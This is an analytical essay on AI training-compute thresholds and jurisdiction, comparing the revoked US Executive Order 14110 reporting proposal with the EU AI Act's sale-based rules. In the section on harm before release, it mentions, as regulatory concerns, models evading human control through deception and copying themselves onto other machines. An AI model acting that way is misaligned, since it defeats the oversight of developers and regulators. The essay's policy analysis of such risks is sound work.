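# Offshore AI training and market withdrawal: what training-compute rules should attach to

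## Compute thresholds and the question of whose law applies

Some AI laws place duties on a developer once training a model takes more than a set amount of computation. The developer may then have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, secure it against theft or report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is one such law, and the United States began to build one under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked. Such a law applies only if the developer or its model has some connection to the state that made the law, so a developer may try to avoid the duties by breaking that connection. It can do so by offshoring, which means training the model outside the country whose rule it would otherwise face, or by withholding, which means not offering the model in a given market, either temporarily or permanently.

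### What training compute is

A model learns from data during a training run, in which many chips work in parallel, often for months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has traveled. Chip speed, measured in operations per second, is a separate quantity.

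There are two ways to estimate it, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, set side by side. One starts from the hardware. Multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, by the length of the run and by the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, which for language models is usually between 20 and 60 percent. The other starts from the model. A language model consists of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into small pieces, or tokens. For every token the model first computes a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter, and then computes how to correct its parameters, at a cost of about four. Hence:

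training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion training tokens. A fuller calculation that includes the extra compute for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 percent more. The hardware method gives a similar result. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations per second, and at 40 percent of that speed they would reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in about 67 days. The two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that Commission guidelines from July 2025 let a provider use either method, with records of the method used. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta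 won't sign code of practice* reports that the tolerance is 30 percent.

There is less agreement on which computation to count than on how to measure it. Most published estimates of training compute cover only pre-training, the last big run on general data. The AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, so a model's total can be higher under the Act than in a research database.

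### Why legislators use it as a trigger

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks and other companies can build into many products) poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

Legislators have several reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models, which can do more harm. Developers have to set aside chips and money before training, so they know in advance whether they will cross the threshold, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. Outsiders can later check the figure, at least in principle, against the computer supplier's bills and records; the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025)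 treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify about developers. Compute is also expensive, which keeps universities and small firms out of scope. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, of $7–10 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and ten times that for 10^26.

Training compute is becoming a worse measure of danger, though. Better methods yield the same ability from less compute, and some kinds of training yield far more ability per operation than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-high, which was probably GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. That training likely took less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4o. Combined with more processing time per answer, it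 raised the score on a test of graduate-level science from 48 to 77 percent.

The argument over thresholds has sharpened in recent weeks. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports his statement and Anthropic's proposal to set the US threshold at 10^25. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the objection of Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, that 10^25 is a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models and would burden small developers. In Europe, critics complain that the existing 10^25 threshold dates from 2023 and will soon cover tens of models, and *AI model providers' outdated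 regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found the Commission unwilling to commit to a change.

So the threshold works best as an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The dispute over where to set it also matters for offshoring. If a leading model can be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the run needs fewer chips, and more countries can probably host it.

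### From which models to whose models

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is the same size whether it takes place in Virginia, Shenzhen or Abu Dhabi, so a compute threshold alone cannot determine whether a given state's rule covers the company that carried out the run. Every threshold rule therefore also needs a jurisdictional hook, which is the fact that brings a person or a model under a state's rule.

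US courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise, as Ryngaert (2021) explains in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, a commentary on an influential summary of US foreign relations law. If a statute imposed a duty on "anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP" without stating what connection to the United States triggers it, an American court would therefore probably apply it only to those who train in the United States.

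The current Restatement describes international law as requiring a "genuine connection" between a state and whatever it regulates. The connection is usually territory or nationality. Security and the universal concern of all states can also supply it, but security has traditionally covered a short list of offenses such as espionage and counterfeiting, and universal concern a short list such as piracy and genocide. Training a model fits neither list well. A compute rule could realistically attach to any of five things.

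The place of training is the simplest of these grounds for jurisdiction. The older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* recognizes a state's power over conduct that happens "wholly or in substantial part" on its territory, which clearly covers running chips in a data center there. But a training run need not happen in one place. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were both trained across several computer clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The engineers who start and steer a run may also be in a different country from the chips. A legislator who relies on the place of training has to decide whether the location of the chips or of the engineers counts, and how large a share of the run is enough.

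Jurisdiction based on nationality does not depend on where the computers are. A state may regulate its own nationals anywhere because, in theory, they owe it obedience even abroad. A company's nationality can be based on the law under which it was organized or the place from which it does business. The United States sometimes uses the first test, sometimes the second and sometimes both, according to the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a handbook for judges. The choice matters for corporate groups because a foreign branch is part of the same company as its head office, while a foreign subsidiary is a separate company, usually organized under the law of the country where it is located. A rule for companies organized at home may therefore not cover the subsidiary.

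A third possibility is to attach the duty to the sale of the model. The AI Act uses the broader term "placing on the market", which means first making a model or system available on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The rule then covers any company that chooses to do business in the EU, wherever the company or its chips are located. This approach is weakest when a model reaches the market only indirectly. Harned describes a developer that trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never markets it in the EU, and uses it to train a smaller "student" that stays below the threshold and is nearly as good. He doubts that this would work, because compute is only one of the grounds on which the EU can find that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in the systemic-risk class.

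A rule based on use or effect within the territory reaches further, since it requires no sale there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites a recital, or explanatory passage, in the AI Act under which the Act should also apply to providers and deployers of AI systems in third countries where the output "is intended to be used in the Union". One of the recital's stated purposes is to prevent circumvention. US antitrust law has long rested on a similar idea. In 1945 the judge Learned Hand called it settled law that a state may impose liability for conduct abroad that has consequences at home. The Restatement limits this to substantial effects. For a model that only its owner uses, someone would have to prove what the effect is and where it falls, which is harder than proving a sale.

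Finally, a state can regulate a developer through its suppliers, by requiring the company that sells it chips or the cloud provider that rents it computing power to check customers, report them or turn them away. A developer with no other tie to the state may still depend on such a supplier. However, cloud providers run data centers in many countries, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that they can face contradictory demands from the country where a data center is located and the country where the company is based. The supplier's link to the state may also be too weak to justify jurisdiction. Ryngaert doubts that every territorial link is strong enough, and gives the example of a foreign payment that touches the United States only because a US bank clears the dollars. A training run abroad whose only American element is the design of the chips raises much the same doubt.

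These grounds for jurisdiction overlap, so one training run can fall under the rules of three or four states at once. International law does little to resolve this. Under the 1987 Restatement, a binding international norm barred states from using their power unreasonably where other states had a stake. The current version treats this only as a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert thinks this change goes too far, although he agrees that states do not follow a firm balancing rule in practice. Legislatures therefore face few legal obstacles to writing laws that apply far beyond their borders.

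### Writing a rule and enforcing it

A state's power to apply a rule to a foreign developer's conduct is separate from its power to make the developer obey. Lawyers call the first jurisdiction to prescribe and the second jurisdiction to enforce. A third kind, jurisdiction to adjudicate, is the power to bring someone before a court. A state can prescribe rules for conduct abroad on any of the grounds above, but its power to enforce them is, in the handbook's words, "primarily territorial". If a US court orders a company to pay and all the company's property is abroad, the United States may not seize it there, even if Congress had the right to make the rule and the court had the right to hear the case. Police and inspectors may not investigate in another country without that country's consent.

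Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1911 that a state may punish someone for acts done elsewhere that were meant to cause harm within the state and did, "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power". Most of the practical difficulty with compute rules is in meeting that condition. A state can meet it if a developer has offices, staff, bank accounts or paying customers there, or depends on a supplier that does, but a developer with none of these can ignore a fine.

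To enforce a compute threshold, a regulator also needs to know how many operations a training run used, and the machines may be abroad. It can check a developer's declared figure against the number of chips and their running time, or check whether the model's test scores are normal for that much compute. Finding undeclared runs is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest identity checks on large cloud customers, a register of big computer clusters and protection for whistleblowers. They add that most verification methods would require international coordination, and that the prospects for thorough checking are limited without new legal frameworks or agreements.

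### Four cases

The following hypothetical cases test each kind of rule. In each case, a general-purpose model is trained using 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds both the European and American thresholds, so only the jurisdictional link is in doubt.

In Case 1, a company organized under US law, with its head office in California, trains its model in a data center in a foreign country that has no compute threshold. A local firm owns the building and the American-designed chips. The company's engineers direct the training run from California. The company then sells access to the model worldwide, including in the United States and the EU.

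In Case 2, a company organized and managed outside both the United States and the EU rents computers in the United States from a US cloud provider and does the whole training run on them. The company has no American office, staff or customers, and it sells the model only in its home country.

In Case 3, a company with its seat outside the EU trains its model outside the EU and sells it in every large market except the EU. It refuses customers with European addresses and has no office or subsidiary in any member state.

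In Case 4, a company trains a model that customers cannot buy, try for free or download. Only the company's employees use it, every day, to write software and do research, including research on the company's next model. Lawyers and policy writers call this internal deployment. The case does not specify where the company is based or where its computers are.

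## The case for rules on developing a model: Executive Order 14110

A developer can keep a model to itself for months after training it, or permanently, as in Case 4, and a rule based on sales does not apply during that time. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, American developers were to report to the government once they planned a large enough training run, whether or not they meant to sell the model.

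### Harm before release

A training run produces the model's parameters, also called its weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training, and without the filters that the developer puts around its own service. A new model is probably worth most to a thief before release, when no rival has anything like it. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights then, the harm is done before the first sale, and a regulator whose powers begin with the sale will have had no chance to check the developer's security.

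A developer's employees use a new model before anyone else does, and they may give it access to the company's code and computers. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general models that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition lists three examples of dangerous abilities: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with either of the last two could do damage from inside the developer's network. The order also required companies to report any tests of whether a model could replicate itself, an ability that is hazardous even during testing because the model could copy itself onto other machines.

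Attaching duties to development also gives a government time to act. Before a training run begins, officials can ask how the developer will protect the weights. Before the model is released, they can warn the operators of power grids or hospitals about software flaws it can find. Once a developer publishes the weights for download, nobody can recall the copies.

Before training there is no model to test, so the first report can cover only plans, computing power and security measures. The case for early reporting is therefore stronger for preventing theft than for preventing accidents. An official can judge a data center's defenses before the model exists, but the useful facts about accidents come from tests on a finished or nearly finished model. The reports are also a new target for thieves. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to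 store it.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require two kinds of report. Companies developing dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to, had to report on their training plans, weights and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

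On January 26, 2024, the Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it believed were developing such models or planning to. In September 2024, the Bureau proposed making this reporting a regular requirement. The proposal, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), had two separate triggers.

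One activity the proposal covered was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including later fine-tuning. It did not make clear whether a long first stage and a later fine-tuning stage, each below the threshold, would count as one run. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and the Bureau planned a separate survey for them.

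The other trigger was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second linking its machines. Reaching that peak takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip Meta used for Llama 3.1. At 40 percent of peak speed, such a cluster would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The order had set a lower network speed, 100 gigabits per second, and counted only machines in a single data center. The Bureau dropped the single-site condition, which made it harder to avoid the trigger by spreading a cluster over several buildings.

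A company that met either trigger, or planned to within six months, had to notify the Bureau by email every quarter. The Bureau would then send questions. The company had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. After filing a notice, a company with nothing further to report still had to confirm this for each of the next seven quarters.

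The questions had to address four topics:

- training activities, both current and planned, and the physical and digital security of the training process;
- who owns and who possesses the weights, and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company has done about them;
- other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about risks to national security.

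The six-month horizon would usually have given the government useful warning. A notice due on April 15 had to list everything planned until October 15, so a developer that decided in March on a September run would have reported it about five months ahead. But because notices were quarterly, a developer that decided on April 20 and started on May 1 would not have had to notify the Bureau until July 15. A run of about 67 days, the length estimated earlier for Llama 3.1 405B, would have ended a week before that. Such late decisions are unlikely at this scale, because developers have to reserve chips well in advance.

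Under the cluster trigger, a company with a large enough cluster might also have had to answer questions about models trained with less than 10^26 operations. A company that gave any notice, even one about only a cluster, could be asked about all four topics. Those topics cover dual-use foundation models in general, and the proposal's definition of such a model contains no compute figure. Covering smaller models would matter now, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations. It is unclear, however, whether a company that rents a cluster has "come into possession" of it.

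The reporting burden was small. In the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the new survey would take respondents about 5,000 hours a year in total. The penalties were small too. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is about 0.01 percent of the roughly estimated $70–100 million cost of a run of 10^26 operations, so the threat of prison probably matters more.

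As the law firm Steptoe points out, the proposal also gave the Bureau power only to collect data, not to order a company to take particular security or safety measures. The government would have needed some other legal power to stop a dangerous run. Mayer Brown expected the reports to inform later controls, which gives a developer a reason to care about the reporting duty even though it requires little.

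### A defense statute as the legal basis

Congress had passed no law on reporting AI training, so the order relied on *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, which lets the President ensure that American industry can supply the military. Section 705 allows the President to demand information, reports and records from "any person" where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The power expressly covers studies of the capacity of the "United States industrial base" to support national defense. Presidents have delegated it to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security regularly uses it to survey industries such as semiconductors.

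The Bureau therefore had to explain why AI models belong in a study of the defense industry. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites, radar and cybersecurity software already use AI. The government thus needs to know how many American companies can build advanced models, and whether those models are reliable enough for military use and secure against attack. It also needs to prepare for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons. This last point is easier to justify because the Act's definition of "national defense" includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Bureau's reasoning is a stronger case for requiring companies to provide information than for a ban or a licensing system.

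How far such a statute reaches abroad depends mostly on whom the government asks for information. An American company that trains on foreign machines is the easy case because it can collect the information and send the email from its head office, so the duty requires no conduct abroad. If the company disobeys a subpoena, section 705 gives jurisdiction to the federal court of any district where it "is found or resides or transacts business".

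The company might reply that a model trained abroad is not part of the American industrial base, but this argument is weak. The Act gives it some support, because a developer that moved all its training abroad might no longer be a "domestic source". The Act defines that term as a business that does, in the United States or Canada, substantially all the research, engineering and production required of it under a government contract for critical technology. But section 705 is not limited to domestic sources. A government that wants to know what American industry can do also has good reason to ask what American companies have moved abroad.

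A foreign company that trains abroad is much harder to reach. The words "any person" are broad, but they do not refer to conduct outside the country, so an American court would probably presume, as usual, that they apply only within the United States. The company's lawyers would also cite a section of the Act that the U.S. Code (2023) lists under the heading "Territorial application of chapter". If the company does no business in the United States, section 705 gives no court the power to enforce a subpoena against it.

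Foreign companies that do business in the United States fall between these two cases. The Act's court provision is broad enough to include them, so the Bureau might have tried to make them report too, but it chose to limit the duty to "covered U.S. persons".

### Who was a covered U.S. person

The proposal defines a covered U.S. person as any U.S. citizen, lawful permanent resident, entity organized under the laws of the United States or any jurisdiction within it ("including foreign branches"), or "person (individual)" located in the United States.

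For companies, then, the test is the law under which they were organized. The location of their management, sales or training does not matter. A company organized in Delaware remains a covered person if it trains in Norway or the United Arab Emirates, and the reference to foreign branches makes clear that this includes any office or data center it operates there in its own name. A company organized in the Cayman Islands is not a covered entity, even if its head office is in San Francisco.

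Steptoe's summary of the definition includes "entities located within the United States", which is broader than the proposal's text, where location applies only to individuals. Under the text, a foreign developer's American office has to report its own training runs and clusters if it is a separate company organized under US law, but the definition does not include an office that is only a branch of the foreign company.

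Neither trigger depended on where the computers were. A cluster's owner had to report its location, so the government would have learned if an American company had built one abroad, but building abroad did not remove the duty to report. The rule was therefore not limited to training in the United States, and an American developer could not have escaped it by moving only its computers.

A developer might have avoided the Commerce proposal by moving the legal entity abroad. The proposal's definition of a covered U.S. person includes foreign branches but doesn't mention foreign subsidiaries. Steptoe infers that subsidiaries are not covered. The inference is sound, because the drafters evidently thought about foreign operations and listed only one kind. Other American rules do address foreign subsidiaries. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule*, which restricts certain investments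 abroad, requires Americans to take "all reasonable steps" to stop a foreign entity they control from making a deal that the rule would forbid them to make. The Commerce proposal has no such clause.

However, using a subsidiary that existed only on paper to avoid the duty would have been risky. The duty applied to whoever was "conducting" a training run, a word the proposal does not define. If the American parent designed the model, supplied the code and decided when to stop the run, the Bureau could have argued that the parent was conducting it, whatever name was on the rental contract for the chips. The definition of a U.S. person also covers individuals. It includes an American engineer employed by the subsidiary anywhere in the world, and an engineer of any nationality who works from California. To apply the duty to these engineers, the Bureau would have had to argue that an employee,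 and not only the employer, conducts a run. That reading is strained, since it would make engineers personally responsible for reporting their employer's secrets, but the text does not exclude it.

To be reasonably safe, a developer would have had to give the foreign subsidiary its own managers, engineers and control over the run, a much larger step than renting foreign chips. The Bureau might also have closed the gap before anyone could use it. It had invited comments until October 11, 2024, and could have added subsidiaries to the final version.

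### The four cases under the proposed rule

The rule would have covered the company in Case 1 because the company is organized under US law, regardless of where the data center is. The local firm that owns the chips is not a covered person, so it would not have had to report the cluster. If the Californian company had assigned the run to a foreign subsidiary, coverage would have been uncertain, because engineers in California direct the run.

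The company in Case 2 would have had no duty to report, even though its whole training run takes place on American soil, because it is a foreign company renting American computers. The US cloud provider might have had to report the cluster if the cluster was large enough, but the rule did not require it to report its customer's training run. Separate provisions of the order dealt with foreign customers of American cloud providers.

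In Case 3, a company outside the EU sells everywhere except the EU. Whether it would have had to report under the order depends on the law under which it was organized. An American company would have had to report regardless of its refusal to serve European customers, while a Japanese company would not have, even if the United States was its largest market.

Case 4 shows the main advantage of a duty based on development. If the company is organized under US law, it would have had to report the training run, how it protects the weights and its test results, even though no customer ever uses the model. The rule would not have applied if the company were organized elsewhere.

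### What replaced it

The rule never became final. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, a little over three months after the comment period closed. Only the January 2024 survey had compelled companies to answer.

By early December 2026, no federal duty to report a training run had replaced the one in Executive Order 14110. The nearest successor is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes. It invites developers to let the government examine certain new models for 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One (2026). Agencies select the models with a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations, not by training compute.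 Participation is voluntary, and the order forbids agencies to require a license or advance clearance for AI products. Even a developer that takes part makes no commitment about how it trains a model or uses it internally. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out.

The administration has nevertheless intervened in individual cases. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such an order can stop the use of a model that officials already know about, but they can't use it to find out which training runs are under way.

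In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as continued self-regulation. On December 3 the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls "nonbinding". The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors may learn much of what the Bureau wanted to know, but a company would not be breaking the law if it failed to keep its commitments.

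Congress is considering several bills but has passed none. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report dangerous capabilities. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three newer proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which they say would formalize what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would apply earlier, with government evaluators inside the companies testing models before internal use as well as before release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take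 effect only after 18 months.

A president who wanted reports sooner could probably use the Defense Production Act to survey AI developers again, as in January 2024, without a new law. Congress had set nearly all of the Act's powers to end on September 30, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. But under section 705, the power to demand information lasts for two years after the Act itself lapses, until at least September 30, 2027. The Bureau also still runs such surveys. Newsroom America lists one from November 2026, covering about 500 manufacturers, under the Act's heading.

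## The case for rules on selling a model: the EU AI Act

The Commerce Department's proposal would have missed a Japanese developer even if most of its customers were American. The EU AI Act would cover that developer as soon as it offered its model to customers in the EU.

### Why attach duties to the sale

A rule based on sales puts everyone who competes for the same customers under the same duties. If the EU had instead copied the American approach and regulated only companies organized in a member state, the French developer Mistral would have to test its most powerful models for dangerous abilities, while its American and Chinese competitors could sell theirs in Paris without doing so. European companies would be at a disadvantage, and European users would gain little protection, since most leading models come from elsewhere. A rule based on the place of training would have much the same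 effect.

Regulating the sale of a model also gives developers no reason to move their data centers. A company that sells in the EU has the same duties under the Act whether it trains in Finland or Texas. It can avoid them only by giving up its European customers, which for most large developers should cost far more than renting chips in another country. Legislators can therefore set demanding standards without much fear of driving data centers abroad, though they still have to worry about losing access to the models.

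The strongest argument for rules on selling a model is that the European Commission can enforce them. It can't send inspectors to a data center in Texas, but it can stop a company from selling a model in Europe.

This leverage depends on the size of the market. If a small country copied the AI Act, developers might stop serving it. Even in the EU, cutting off a model hurts European businesses that have built products on it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, advises project managers to list a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk. Developers also know that a ban would hurt these businesses, which makes the threat somewhat less credible.

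### Whom the Act covers

Article 2(1)(a) of the Act covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the Union market, whether or not the provider is based in the Union. A provider is a person or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), supplying a model for distribution or use in the Union counts as placing it on the market.

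The words "has one developed" close the American proposal's gap for foreign subsidiaries. Under the AI Act, a parent company that sells a model in Europe under its own name is the provider even if a subsidiary did all the development. If the subsidiary sells the model instead, the subsidiary is the provider.

The duties increase with compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

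A provider that contests the presumption must prove that its model does not match the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The comparison is with the best models at the time, so the presumption should become easier to contest for a model just above 10^25 FLOP as the leading models improve. The Commission does not accept the argument that the provider's safeguards have made the model safe. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. That power matters more now that leading models need less training compute.

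Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. A developer that decided on April 20 to start a run on May 1 would have to notify the Commission by May 4, while the quarterly reporting in the Commerce proposal would have given it until July 15. However, the notice contains much less than the American survey would have. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it was estimated, so the Commission has to ask separately about security or test results.

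A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorized representative in the Union before it places a model on the market. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has completed the required paperwork, keeps a copy of the technical documentation for the authorities and answers their requests. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The representative gives the Commission a contact in Europe, but not necessarily assets it could seize. It may be a specialist firm, such as Prighter, that represents many foreign companies and holds none of their property. To collect a fine from a company without European assets, the Commission would still depend mainly on the company's wish to keep selling in Europe.

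### What counts as placing a model on the market

The Commission interprets the phrase broadly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, lists the Commission's examples. A developer can place a model on the market by offering it through a programming interface, a cloud service, a software library or a public download site. It can also do so by copying the model onto a customer's computers, or by building it into a chatbot or a mobile app. (The list includes some models used for internal processes as well, which raises questions of its own.)

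Few of these routes require the developer to have anything in Europe. A company can answer European customers' requests from servers in Virginia and still place its model on the Union market. Publishing the weights for free download can also count, if the company does it as part of its business. A developer that wants to stay outside the Act therefore has to keep European customers out, because avoiding a European office isn't enough.

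A developer also has to consider who its customers sell to. For example, a Californian developer might sell a model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in Germany. The Californian developer has sold nothing in Germany, but under the guidelines it is generally still the provider of the model, and the Canadian company is the provider of the accounting system.

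But if the Californian company has clearly excluded such use, the Canadian company also becomes the provider of the model and takes on a model provider's duties. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the exclusion has to cover both distribution of the model in the EU and its integration into AI systems meant for the EU market. A developer that blocks European addresses but lets foreign customers use its model in products they sell in Europe has probably not done enough. Written terms that forbid such products would be safer.

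This arrangement makes a company responsible for every model that reaches the EU, but that company may be badly placed to meet the obligations. The Canadian company did not train the model and may never have seen the weights. It would have to document training data it knows little about and, above 10^25 FLOP, assess the risks of a model that it can only query over the internet. Without the developer's help, it could comply only by keeping its program out of the EU. So when a developer excludes the EU, law-abiding companies that build on its model will often have to stay out of the EU too. Less scrupulous ones may sell there anyway, and the Commission will find it harder to supervise many small foreign software firms than a few famous developers.

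Modifying a model rarely shifts responsibility in this way. The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as a new provider only if the change is significant, and it assumes the change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is 10^26 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

The guidelines do not bind providers. They describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. A developer that relies on an exclusion clause therefore depends on the Commission's current view of the Act.

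### Copyright and training abroad

The Act's rules do not depend on where a model was trained, though its copyright requirement complicates this. Every provider of a general-purpose model, even one trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting the reservations that copyright owners make under Article 4(3) of the 2019 Copyright Directive. That directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyze them by computer, unless the owner has reserved the right to make such copies. A newspaper can reserve this right with a machine-readable notice on its website.

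The EU AI Act's *Recital 106* applies the duty to have a copyright policy to any provider that places a model on the Union market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the training data was copied. Suppose an American company copies a French newspaper's articles onto servers in Virginia, although the newspaper has reserved its rights, and then sells the model in Paris. Under the recital, the company's policy should have kept those articles out of the training data, even if American law allowed the copying.

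João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, has objected that copyright is territorial. Each country's law governs copying within that country, so French law does not normally apply to copies made in Virginia. If so, a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright" need not cover those copies, because Union law doesn't govern them. The wording about other jurisdictions also appears only in a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, but a recital cannot create a duty missing from the articles.

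The reply, given in the recital, is that providers should compete on a level playing field. Without the rule, a developer that trained in France would have to leave out reserved works, while a competitor could train on them in Virginia and sell a possibly better model to the same French customers. Developers would then have a reason to train outside the EU, which a rule based on sales should avoid.

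The objection also has a legal answer. The duty sets a condition for selling a product in Europe, and the Commission enforces it. The duty does not make the copying in Virginia an infringement of French copyright or give the newspaper a claim for damages over those copies. The EU has set conditions on foreign production before. For example, it restricts the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, including some tested abroad.

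This answer shows that the EU could impose such a condition, but it is less clear that it has. The legislature put the words about foreign training in a recital rather than in Article 53, which contains the duty, and the article's text fits either reading. A cautious provider will follow the recital, since the Commission probably will, but the territorial argument would be a serious defense in court.

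The rule gives a developer that might later want European customers a reason to respect European reservations from the start, wherever it trains. The developer can add documentation after training, but it cannot easily remove a newspaper's articles from what a model has learned. The Commission does not demand retraining for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 if retraining is impossible or disproportionate and the provider explains why. Newer models have to comply from the day they enter the market.

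### Does a rule on sales act too late?

Several of the AI Act's duties begin long before the sale if the developer intends to sell the model in the EU. If they began only on the day of the sale, the Act would do nothing about thefts or accidents before release.

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout that lifecycle, and must protect both the model and the computers that hold it. Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes risks that may stem from development. The provider's duty to notify the Commission can arise before training starts.

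The European Commission also treats everything a provider later develops from the same pre-training run as the same model. If a developer sells one version in Europe and then trains it further in-house, its duties under the Act therefore cover the improved version too. A new pre-training run, however, creates a new model, and whether the Act applies to that model again depends on the developer's plans for it.

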